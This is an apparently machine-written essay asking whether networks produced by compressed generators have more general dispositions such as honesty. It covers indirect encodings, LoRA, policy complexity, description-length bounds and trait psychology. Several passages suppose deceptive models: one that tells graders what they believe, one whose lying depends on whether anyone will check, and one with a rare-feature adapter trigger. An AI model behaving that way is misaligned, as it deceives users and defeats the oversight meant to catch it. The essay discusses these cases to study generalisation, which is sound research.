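# Do policies produced by a compressed generator have more general dispositions?

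## Policies, generators and what compression can mean

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network acts on the next. Training can adjust every weight separately, or it can adjust a much shorter description that generates the weights, roughly as a genome gives rise to a brain whose connections it is far too small to list. It is an open question whether a network generated from a short description acts from a general disposition, a tendency with one cause in the agent that shows even in situations it never trained on, or still has a bundle of situational patterns, habits tied to particular features of the training conditions. The difference matters for traits like honesty and cooperation, which are of little use if they hold only in situations that resemble the training set.

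Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used a simulated four-legged walking robot. Its network takes in 28 numbers about the body's position and speed, passes them through layers of 128 and 64 units, and outputs 8 numbers that move the joints. The network therefore has 28 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 8 = 12,288 connections. One way to make the robot walk is to search for a good weight for each connection. Another, used by Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, is to start from random weights and have all the connections share a few hundred rules for changing their strength while the robot moves.

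Weights tuned one by one may suit one body on one floor and nothing else. A few hundred rules have to serve thousands of connections at once, which leaves less room for tailoring, so perhaps what they capture is something about walking that still works when a leg is damaged. (Perhaps. In this particular experiment the robots with shared rules barely moved, so the case illustrates the idea without lending it any support.)

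### The basic terms

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π_θ: S → P(A), where θ is the list of weights. For every situation in the set S, the policy gives a probability to each action in the set A. Training changes θ until the agent does better by some measure, such as how far a robot walks. Evolutionary methods try many slightly altered versions of θ and move towards the ones that score well. Gradient methods use the error to calculate which way to change each weight.

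In a direct encoding, training adjusts a separate entry for every connection in the network. An indirect encoding is a compact description that some procedure expands into a much larger network. *Indirect encodings*, a draft chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, illustrates the difference with a four-legged walker. Under a direct encoding, evolution has to invent the control of each leg separately. An engineer would design one leg's controller and copy it four times with a shift in timing. The hope is that, with an indirect encoding, the search will find such copies without an engineer. The description can be short because of regularity, meaning repetition or symmetry in the network that can be stated once and reused.

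The generator is whatever produces the network's weights. It can be a formula, a growth programme, a set of learning rules, or a second neural network, called a hypernetwork. A generator need not be small, but a compressed generator has far fewer free parameters than the network it produces. The compression ratio is the network's parameter count divided by the generator's.

A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting the accidental details of its training data. Palm and colleagues hypothesised that a cap on the number of rules would act as one. Researchers check whether a regulariser has worked by testing the network out of distribution, which means in conditions that differ systematically from those of training. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to balance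 a pole on a cart, with pole lengths between 0.45 and 0.55 and push forces between 7 and 13, then tested it on lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and forces from 1 to 40. A habit that fits only poles close to the training lengths could explain success at length 0.5, but it is a less plausible explanation for success at 1.7.

### Five things that go by the name of compression

In the simplest case, a small generator produces all the weights. In a version that Bai and colleagues describe, the search adjusts a few coefficients of a cosine transform, the mathematics behind common image compression, and the transform fills in the full weight matrix. Every weight comes from this short description, so the description limits which networks training can reach. Changing one coefficient changes weights across the whole matrix, which makes it hard to add an exception for one odd situation without disturbing everything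 else. This is why one might expect the resulting policies to be more general. How far that expectation holds is a question for the theory of description length.

A different practice leaves a large network as it is and compresses only the change to it. The best-known technique is the low-rank adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W₀ of a trained language model, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W₀ alone and places two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. For an input x the layer now computes

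W₀x + BAx,

and only A and B change. *BaLoRA* (2026) keeps the same layout, with B at zero when training starts so that the adapter at first does nothing.

GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues used as an example, has matrices 12,288 wide (the match with the robot's number of connections is a coincidence). A square matrix of that width holds 12,288² = 150,994,944 weights. A rank-1 adapter has 2 × 12,288 = 24,576 trainable numbers, 6,144 times fewer, and a rank-2 adapter has 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried. With rank-4 adapters on only some of the matrices, the file that stores a new version of the model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

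But anyone who runs the adapted model still needs all 350 gigabytes of W₀, and the behaviour depends on everything in it. A small update can also be narrow. At rank 1, the extra term BAx pushes the layer's output in one fixed direction, in proportion to how well the input matches one pattern. An adapter whose pattern is present in nearly every input changes the output nearly everywhere, while one whose pattern is a rare feature changes it almost only where that feature appears. Both adapters have 24,576 parameters, so we can't tell from the count alone whether an adapter makes a general change or responds to a rare trigger.

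Sharing learning rules is another practice again. Here the description doesn't state the weights; it states how they change with experience. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017), in *Born to Learn*, review a long line of such networks, in which evolution shapes the learning and experience does the rest. In the walking robot, the change in the weight between units i and j at each moment is

η (A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D),

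where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the two units. (These A and B are single numbers and have nothing to do with the adapter's matrices.) A rule is thus five numbers. Najarro and Risi gave every connection its own rule, which takes 5 × 12,288 = 61,440 numbers. That is a generator, but it is five times *larger* than the network it governs. Recent robot controllers can have the same shape: in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) each connection still has its own coefficients and its own learning rate. Learning rules as such compress nothing.

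Compression comes from connections sharing rules. In one setting, Palm and colleagues allowed one rule for every 32 connections, or 384 rules of 5 numbers each. Replacing 12,288 weights with 1,920 numbers suggests a compression ratio of 6.4, but the description also has to record which rule each connection uses. A choice among 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the 12,288 choices add roughly 105,000 bits to the 61,000 or so needed for the rules themselves at 32 bits per number. A plain list of the weights would take about 393,000 bits, so the actual saving is a factor of about 2.4. During the search, the method also kept an adjustable score for every pairing of a connection with a rule, which came to some 4.7 million numbers. Palm and colleagues say they aimed to limit the number of rules and left limiting the number of parameters or bits to later work. Compression ratios in general still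 need careful reading, since the ratio for this one robot is 6.4, 2.4 or far less than 1, depending on what one counts.

Engineers also compress networks after training. Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least, and quantisation stores each remaining weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. Both methods are meant to preserve the finished policy. They can show that the policy had a shorter description than its raw list of weights, but they can't affect which policy training found. If the compression is faithful, a model that deceives its users in certain situations will still deceive them in those situations afterwards. Training could aim for the small network from the start, but Palm and colleagues point out that this is often hard, even though networks can often lose most of their connections without losing performance.

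### When the action depends less on the situation

The remaining use of the word comes mostly from cognitive science, and it concerns something else entirely. The size of the network's description plays no part in it. What counts is how much the agent's action depends on the situation it is in. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call this quantity policy complexity and define it as the mutual information between states and actions:

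I(S;A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)].

Here P(s) is how often situation s comes up, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in it, and P(a) is how often the agent takes a overall. Suppose someone sees one of three equally common pictures and must press one of three keys. If each picture has its own key and the person always gets it right, I(S;A) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If two of the pictures share a key, I(S;A) falls to 0.92 bits. If the person presses the same key for every picture, or picks keys at random without looking, I(S;A) is zero. In this usage, compressing a policy means making it less state-dependent, and *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* also describes it this way.

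An agent with a cap on I(S;A) does best with a policy of the form

π(a|s) ∝ exp[β·Q(s,a) + log P(a)],

where Q(s,a) is the reward to expect from action a in situation s, and β grows with the agent's capacity. When β is large, the reward term decides. When β is close to zero, the second term takes over and the agent does what it usually does.

People show this pull towards the usual action. Lai and Gershman had 200 people play the picture-and-key game online. In one version, a single picture came up three times as often as each of the others, and players drifted towards its key even for the other pictures, preferring it to another wrong key that paid the same. The effect was small. In another version, one key was correct for all three pictures, while two of the pictures also had a second key that paid equally. Players favoured the shared key, and they earned more with a simpler policy than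 in a version where every picture had its own key. Compression was sensible there because the same action was right for every picture. A third version cut the time allowed to respond from two seconds to one. Policy complexity and earnings both fell, and players more often pressed the common key for the one picture where it was not the best choice. This last result fits a blunt habit, since players acted more uniformly across situations because they took less notice of them.

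In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) tested whether the same kind of pressure helps an artificial agent in new conditions. At each step, they subtracted from the reward a penalty for choosing actions that depart from the agent's overall action frequencies. The agents crossed small grid worlds with holes or a cliff to avoid, and the layout of these hazards changed every 100 episodes, through 20 layouts. Without the penalty, performance dropped sharply at each change. As the penalty increased, the drop shrank towards zero, but the agents' final performance on each layout also fell steadily.

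The smaller drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that never did well on the old layout has little return to lose. Wu and Sims measured the drop as the average return in the first 20 episodes on the new layout minus the average in the last 20 on the old one. At the heaviest penalties this difference was even positive, which they attributed to agents that were still learning when the layout changed.

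Lu and colleagues got a better result by putting the limit one step earlier. In their pole-balancing agent, an encoder turns the state S into a noisy internal code Z, and the part that chooses the action receives only Z. Training penalises I(Z;S), the information that the code carries about the state. This also limits how much the action can depend on the state, because later processing can't restore information about S that Z has lost. This rule is the data-processing inequality, which *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) states in work on robust control as I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z). The ordinary policy did well in training but failed on pole lengths it hadn't been trained on. The policy with the limited code handled almost all of them, and with the limit well tuned it scored above 195 out of 200 even with poles of length 6.8, more than ten times the longest in training.

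As Lu and colleagues kept raising the penalty, the number of unseen combinations of length and force that the policy could handle, out of 20, first rose and then fell sharply. The noise may first remove details the policy can do without, such as the exact length of the pole, and later remove ones it needs, such as which way the pole is leaning. Some theory supports the initial rise. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), on robots that learn by imitation, adapts a bound under which the expected error on new data grows with the information that the internal code keeps about the input. But this type of bound only covers new data from the same source as the training sample, so it doesn't apply to a pole ten times as long.

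So a limit on I(S;A) can work against the other kinds of compression, or at least against the reason for being interested in them. Imagine an agent that answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer yes. If it always says yes, I(S;A) is zero. If it always tells the truth or always lies, I(S;A) is one bit. Strong enough pressure to reduce I(S;A) therefore favours the agent that ignores the questions, and it doesn't distinguish the honest agent from the liar. If honesty is a general disposition, it is general at the level of the rule, which requires the answers to vary with the facts.

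A policy can have a short description and still have high I(S;A). With 1,024 equally common situations and 1,024 actions, the policy "choose the action with the same number as the situation" takes one line to state, but its I(S;A) is 10 bits, the highest possible. An arbitrary one-to-one pairing of situations with actions also has an I(S;A) of 10 bits, but takes nearly 8,800 bits to write down. A small generator could easily produce the first policy, and the second would be hard to produce with one, but a penalty on I(S;A) is the same for both.

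The penalty for rare exceptions is also very small. An agent that does one thing in 999 situations out of 1,000 and something else in the last has an I(S;A) of about 0.011 bits, close to the zero bits of an agent that always does the same thing. If the exception is a situation where the agent benefits from deception, this kind of compression does very little to remove the deception.

Most experiments on whether compression makes behaviour general study networks whose weights come from a smaller generator. These include much of neuroevolution, networks trained through an imitation of the genome's bottleneck, and hypernetworks that are smaller than the networks they generate. A handful of experiments study shared learning rules, and few study pruning or quantisation. The evidence from language models, which comes closest to testing honesty in the ordinary sense, nearly all concerns small updates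 to a model rather than small models. Even a strong result about I(S;A) needs a further argument before it counts for or against claims about these other kinds of compression.

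## What makes a disposition general

Fragility is an example of a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because calling it fragile is a claim about what would happen if somebody did. In the simplest analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

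That analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass in thick packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, yet it seems as fragile as ever; the packing masks the disposition. Conversely, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if someone struck it near a man who tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. Similarly, if an operator runs a second program that corrects a language model's false statements, users get true answers, but they would be wrong to credit the model with honesty.

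David Manley and Ryan Wasserman later proposed that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the C-cases, where each case specifies every detail that could make a difference. This version allows degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another, and it suits trained agents because a researcher can sample cases and count how often the agent does M. The difficulty is deciding which cases to include and how much weight to give each. An agent that tells the truth in 99 of 100 sampled cases looks honest, but less so if the 99 were trivia questions and the other was the only case where lying would have benefited it.

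Some dispositions are single-track, meaning they pair one condition with one response. Solubility, for example, pairs being in water with dissolving. Others are multi-track, with many such pairs. An electron's charge disposes it to be subject to a different force at each distance from another charge, and Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that any disposition whose triggering condition is a variable quantity must have infinitely many tracks. Honesty is surely multi-track too, since it includes answering truthfully, admitting a mistake nobody has noticed, and reporting failed trials. So a long list of conditions and responses could describe one disposition or hundreds. A single property of the electron accounts for its whole list, and we want to find out whether the same is true of a trained network.

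### Breadth, unity and right content

A general disposition, as defined earlier, has both breadth and unity. Breadth means that it shows in many kinds of situation, and unity means that one internal cause produces the behaviour in all of them. People who call a disposition general may mean either of these. They often also assume, without saying so, that it has the right content, meaning that it is the tendency somebody wanted the agent to have. The definition doesn't require this, since an agent could have a general disposition to lie.

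Breadth, unity and right content can each occur without the other two. Suppose a chatbot learned to flatter its users in 5,000 kinds of conversation through 5,000 separate rounds of training, each of which adjusted a separate set of weights. Its flattery has only breadth, because no single component produces it and its developers wanted candour. If a rank-1 adapter responds to one rare feature of the input and makes a model praise a certain brand of shoe whenever marathons come up, that tendency has only unity. Now suppose a model admits its mistakes in arithmetic because of one habit and its mistakes in translation because of another, and never admits any other mistakes. Its admissions have only right content, because its developers wanted both habits but the habits are separate and cover just two subjects.

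A disposition causes the most trouble when it is broad and unified but has the wrong content. Suppose one agent gives the true answer to every question, while another gives whatever answer its grader believes. Training for honesty usually relies on graders. If the graders always know the truth, the two agents give the same answers throughout training, and no one can tell from the training record which agent is which. But if a later grader thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the truthful agent will still answer Canberra, while the other will answer Sydney.

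If 20 yes-or-no situations lie outside the training set, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different policies behave identically on the training set. Most of them follow no recognisable pattern. Something other than the training data must make some of these policies more likely than others, and one candidate is the form of the network's description.

### A machine with every answer on tape

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that is a problem for any definition of a mental trait in terms of behaviour alone. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle record on tape every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations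 that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

If the judge chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of ten turns, the list would have to cover 10³⁰ different sequences of remarks. But it would be finite, and the machine would pass the test. By Block's account, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

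Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is an equally good example for honesty. If the programmers record only honest replies, the machine has the right content and, within its one-hour limit, full breadth. But it lacks unity, because each reply is stored separately on the tape, and someone could replace one with a lie without affecting the others.

Without the search mechanism, the honest behaviour would stop everywhere at once, but that doesn't make the mechanism the kind of common cause that unity requires. It explains why the machine replies at all, but not why the replies are honest, since it would play a tape of lies just as well. The programmers do explain the honesty, but they aren't part of the machine. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that are somebody else's, although the person at the other end of a radio hears each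 question, while the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Human graders could be related to a trained network as the programmers are to the machine. If the graders are consistent, their consistency will appear in the network's answers, and the network need not contain any one thing that accounts for it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes his conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. The one-hour limit gives this argument some support, since Block grants that each tape serves for a test of a given length and that a longer test needs a longer tape. The machine has nothing to say in the sixty-first minute, when an honest person could still answer honestly. Studying networks may not require settling this dispute. On either view, good behaviour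 on the listed cases can't establish unity, so a researcher has to test cases beyond the list or look inside the network.

### Honesty in schoolchildren

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren, mostly between 8 and 16, chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed that no one would find out. In some tests, children marked their own papers from an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had a record of their original answers. In others, they had to trace or mark small targets with their eyes shut, and a high score meant that they had peeked. Other tests used coins that children could pocket, or questionnaires on which they could claim to behave better than anyone does.

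Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of specific habits, each tied to its own type of situation. The average correlation between different tests, such as one for cheating and one for stealing, was only about 0.23, lower than we would expect if honesty were one strong trait. A child's result on one test accounted for only about 5% of the variation in results on another. The habits did last, though. Children who copied from the key on one test were very likely to copy from it on a similar test half a year later, with a correlation of 0.79.

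Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reported correlations of similar size across much of personality psychology, seldom above 0.3. The book gained a reputation for denying that people have stable personalities, but Mischel complained a few years later that this was a misreading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016).

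*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) brought this research into moral philosophy. It distinguishes robust traits, which Doris later called global, from local ones. Someone with a global trait of compassion acts compassionately across a wide variety of situations, including those that make it hard. A local trait is reliable only within a narrow type of situation. Doris's best-known example is an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin in which a stranger dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin return helped, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. A person might then be reliably "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate" but reliably fail to help when they haven't found a dime.

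This experiment has had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Doris's broader argument doesn't depend on it. He points out that we see even close friends in a limited range of situations, so their behaviour may seem regular because their circumstances are. A network's behaviour may likewise seem regular because researchers test it only under conditions resembling its training. Doris doesn't claim that people have no traits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes that interpretation as a common misreading. All the main parties now accept that behaviour depends on the person and the situation together.

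The usual statistical reply is that a single test is a poor measure of anything. Seymour Epstein made this case in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), where averages over many days proved far more stable than behaviour on any one day. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, then the correlation between the average of k tests and the average of another k is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this comes to 0.73. By that measure, children who are more honest than others over nine temptations will mostly be more honest over the next nine too. (Averaging over repetitions of the *same* situation is a different matter. It makes the measure of each habit more reliable, but won't turn several narrow habits into a broad one.)

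But suppose we want to predict what a child will do on one further test. On the same assumption, the nine-test average correlates with the result of a tenth test at only

√k · r / √[1 + (k − 1)r] ≈ 0.41,

and however many tests we add, this can't rise above √0.23, or about 0.48. So both sides have the numbers right, and they are interested in different things. An average is useful to someone who wants to know how often an agent will lie over a million ordinary conversations. It is much less useful to someone who is worried about one unusual situation where a lie would do great damage.

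### One cause can produce uneven behaviour

Low correlations are direct evidence against breadth but weaker evidence against unity. In *Virtue, Character and Situation*, Webber (2006) replies to Doris by treating a trait as an inclination of a certain strength. Someone with a moderate inclination to tell the truth might do so when it has no downside but stop when it would embarrass them publicly. Their behaviour is inconsistent, but the same inclination is present each time, and in some situations it is outweighed by something stronger.

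Mischel and his colleagues came to a similar view from observations at a children's summer camp. One child might be verbally aggressive when teased by another child, while a second might not. Each had a characteristic profile of responses to situations, which Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described as a set of "if… then…" relations. The behaviour changes with the situation, but the personality behind it stays the same. They also separated the features an observer would use to describe a situation from those that matter to the person in it. A bowling alley and an office have little in common, but a man who hears criticism of himself in both may become defensive in both. Researchers who sort situations by place could easily miss what his reactions have in common.

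A good disposition should produce some variation in behaviour. Defenders of virtue ethics have argued that a person of good character should respond differently to different circumstances, and that the experiments sometimes mistake this for inconsistency. That may explain the behaviour of the seminary students in a study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, who were on their way to give a talk. Of those in no hurry, 63% stopped to help a man slumped in apparent distress, against 10% of those who were late, and being late is at least some reason not to stop. It doesn't explain the dime experiment, because nobody would give an empty coin slot as a reason for walking past. For an artificial agent, too, it matters whether the behaviour varies with something relevant, such as whether a statement is true, or with something irrelevant, such as the layout of the prompt.

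The philosopher Christian Miller takes a position between the view that people have virtues and the view that they have only local habits. He holds that most people have mixed traits, which apply across many situations but contain both good and bad tendencies. If he is right about people, a global trait is not necessarily a good one.

### Do language models have stable traits?

Language models also give inconsistent answers to personality questionnaires, much as Mischel found that people behave inconsistently across situations. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato et al., 2025) found that changing only the order of the questions could shift a model's scores considerably. Larger models were only somewhat more stable, and answers typically varied by over 0.3 points on a five-point scale even among models with more than 400 billion parameters.

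Even a stable score would be weak evidence of a general disposition, because it measures only how the model describes itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in tasks that measured, for instance, risk-taking and deference to the user's opinion. Models with more training in following instructions described themselves more consistently, but their descriptions didn't reliably predict what they did. Telling a model to adopt a persona changed its self-description as intended but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour.

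People aren't good at predicting their own behavior either. Doris reports that when Stanley Milgram asked people how far they would go if an experimenter told them to give a stranger electric shocks, the average answer was about 150 volts and nobody expected to go beyond 300. In one standard version of the experiment, 65% went all the way to 450.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations from the ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude models and identified 3,307 values that the models expressed. Some, like transparency, appeared in many contexts. Others appeared mainly in a few, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. This closely resembles an "if… then…" profile. One stable set of priorities could produce it, since boundaries are more relevant to relationships than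 to spreadsheets, but so could a large number of separate habits. Observation alone can't show which explanation is right. All three studies also concern models that are now at least a year old.

### Three tests for a network

Researchers can run experiments on networks that Hartshorne and May couldn't run on children. The simplest is to leave a whole kind of situation out of training and see how the agent behaves in it. This tests breadth only if the new situation really is of a different kind. In the earlier pole-balancing experiment, a pole of length 6.8 is far outside the training range, but it is still one pole on one cart. To test honesty, a developer might train a model on factual questions and on reports about its own mistakes, and then test it in negotiations, which were left out of training. The bowling alley example shows how such a test could mislead. The developer may think a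 negotiation is quite unlike a quiz, while the model responds to some feature that both share, such as a sign that someone will check the answer. To test for the right content as well, the developer must include some new situations where the wanted tendency and its likely imitations lead to different actions, such as a question about Australia that the grader gets wrong.

A second test repeats the schoolchildren study with separately trained agents in place of children. A researcher trains many networks in the same way from different random starting weights, measures the honesty of each in several kinds of situation, and calculates the correlations across networks. If the networks that are more honest in negotiations also admit mistakes more readily, a common cause is likely. That cause may not be honesty, because some networks may have learned more than others and so do better at everything.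 The researcher should therefore also measure general ability and control for it. The method needs many networks, since with fewer than about 70, a correlation of 0.23 would not pass the usual test for being different from zero. It also needs networks that differ in honesty. If every network were perfectly honest everywhere, their honesty would be as broad as possible, but there would be no correlation to calculate.

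The most direct test of unity is to change one internal component and see whether the behaviour shifts in every kind of situation. The test is practical, because researchers have found single directions in language models' internal activity that shift behaviour broadly. On Block's machine, altering one entry on the tape would change one conversation, while damaging the search mechanism would ruin all of them. Anyone who measured only honesty would mistake the second result for unity. The researcher therefore has to check that the change affects honesty but leaves other traits, such as fluency and knowledge, roughly as they were. Preferably, turning the component up should also make the agent more honest, and turning it down should make it less honest. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a network may contain several copies of the same mechanism, and the others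 can keep working when a researcher switches one off.

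## Why a short description should favour a general rule, and where the argument can fail

Many policies fit any given training data equally well. The argument for compressed generators is that a short description favours the policies that follow general rules. A small generator can produce only networks with short descriptions, and these networks compute simple functions. Among the functions that fit the training data, the simple ones treat most situations alike, because every distinction between situations takes extra description. By this reasoning, the agent will keep doing in new situations what it learned to do in training.

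Each step holds under some conditions and fails under others. It is easiest to see which in a case small enough to count.

### Counting bits for ten features

Suppose an agent observes ten yes-or-no features and must decide whether to act. It can face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. If the right decision follows no pattern, the shortest description of the policy is a 1,024-bit table, with one bit for each situation. The policy "always act" can be described in a bit or two.

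Most policies of interest are rules with some exceptions. An isolated exception has to single out one situation among 1,024, which takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Twenty of them take 200 bits, or about 139 if the order of the list doesn't matter. "Act unless feature 7 is on" is much cheaper. It has to name one of ten features and say whether on or off triggers the exception, a choice among 20 that takes about 4.3 bits, and it reverses the decision in 512 situations at once. An exception for all situations where three particular features have particular values takes 9.9 bits and covers 128 situations, so it costs about as much as an exception for a single one. (These figures leave out the few bits needed to say which kind of rule is coming.)

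A generator with 30 bits to spare therefore has room for three isolated exceptions, or for six that each depend on one feature and together affect nearly every situation. Compression removes scattered exceptions but leaves systematic ones. This is reassuring if the concern is that an agent has memorised quirks of its training set. It is less reassuring for a trait like honesty, because one of those features could be whether anyone will check the answer.

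Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found that compression removed scattered detail first in real networks. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on sequences of whole numbers, some produced by short arithmetic programs and others random. As they stored the weights at lower and lower precision, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the patterned ones. A random sequence is like a list of isolated exceptions, because no part of it helps to predict the rest. The experiment had no equivalent of feature 7, but by the bit count a systematic exception should survive along with the patterns.

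### Paying for the rule and for its mistakes

A short description is no use if it gets the training data wrong, so mistakes have to count too. The minimum description length principle adds the two costs together. In its simplest version, which Peter Grünwald sets out in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for the data D is the one that minimises

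L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number it takes to state the data with the hypothesis's help.

With 1,000 training examples, identifying one that the rule gets wrong takes about 10 bits. Suppose the right decision differs from the rule in one odd situation, and an exception for it takes 10 bits. If the situation came up once in training, the exception saves as many bits as it adds. If it came up five times, the exception saves 50 bits, so the shortest total description includes it. An exception for feature 7 takes only 4.3 bits, so it shortens the total if it prevents a single mistake and causes none. But if feature 7 was off in all 1,000 examples, the exception prevents no mistakes, and the plain rule is 4.3 bits shorter.

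The argument is strongest in that last case, where training gave no information about feature 7 and the shorter description extends the trained behaviour to situations where the feature is on. The margin is small, though, and disappears if training rewards the exception even once or twice. Compression does not prevent a policy from learning a systematic exception that the training data supports.

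Researchers have applied this reasoning to neural networks for over thirty years. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) argued that a network will generalise well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs for its training cases. Their method adds random noise to each weight and adjusts the amount of noise during training. If the network still works when a weight is noisy, that weight needs only a few digits. The method limits the information in the weights, but training still adjusts every weight separately.

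Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) used a more ambitious measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity. A network's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, so a million weights that follow a short formula count as simple. No procedure can compute this length in general, but one can search for short programs whose networks solve the task. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, reports that earlier searches of this kind, in a language resembling assembly code, found simple networks with excellent generalisation. It replaces that language with one whose instructions are frequency coefficients, similar to the cosine scheme described earlier, which makes the short description a compressed generator in the full sense.

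### What a compression bound guarantees

Learning theory can turn the intuition into a guarantee. Fix a code in advance, so that every possible rule h has a description of L(h) bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of independent training examples. A single rule chosen in advance will seldom look much better on a random sample than it really is. A learner that can choose among a vast number of rules after seeing the sample will probably find one that looks good by luck. But there are at most 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so there are too few short ones for luck to be a likely explanation. The proof doesn't require the world to be simple. It relies only on short descriptions being scarce.

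With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error of a 100-bit rule can exceed its training error by at most 0.06. For a 1,000-bit rule, the limit is 0.19. For a network of 12,288 weights at 32 bits each, it is about 3.7. Theorists call a bound like this vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and so the bound guarantees nothing.

For years, nearly all bounds for realistic networks were vacuous. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first useful bounds at a practical scale by compressing trained image classifiers, though they were still far from tight. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) did the same for language models with a method called SubLoRA. SubLoRA trains a short list of numbers, expands it into low-rank adapters with a fixed random matrix, and adds the adapters to random starting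 weights. A random seed reproduces everything except the short list, so SubLoRA is also a compressed generator. The language models with the best bounds, however, wrote ungrammatical text.

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues got better guarantees with gentler compression. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a data point, where earlier work had treated each document as one. With billions of data points, they could use longer descriptions and still get a useful guarantee. For a small GPT-2 compressed with SubLoRA, they could guarantee only that the model's first choice of next token was wrong at most 90% of the time, while a scheme that compressed less brought this down to 76%. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, with weights stored at two bits each, the figure was 47.5% for the version with 7 billion parameters and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion. So the smallest possible generator doesn't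 get the best guarantee, because beyond some point the extra training error outweighs the benefit of a shorter description.

These bounds apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) counts this as a drawback and offers bounds that need no compression. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that description length matters in practice. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, they imagined someone sending the labels of a training set to a receiver who trains a network as the labels arrive. The better the network already predicts the next batch of labels, the fewer bits that batch takes. The total number of bits, minus the bits needed to send the labels using the finished network, gives an estimate of the information that went into learning. Across 540 networks trained on small photographs,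 this estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. Another estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.08, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of calculating it. A claim that compressed networks generalise better may therefore depend heavily on the measure of compression.

For dispositions, the main problem with all these results is again that the test data come from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues split one pool of examples at random. The 2024 bounds for language models are even narrower, covering only new continuations of contexts that appeared in training. If the 100-bit rule made no mistakes on its 10,000 examples, the bound still allows an error rate of up to 6%. If feature 7 is on in 5% of situations, the rule could be wrong in every one of them. An agent following such a rule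 would always be wrong in a place where feature 7 is always on, and this would not contradict the theorem. To conclude that the rule will behave correctly in new conditions, one has to assume that the shortest rule for the old conditions is also the right rule for the new ones.

### Short in which language?

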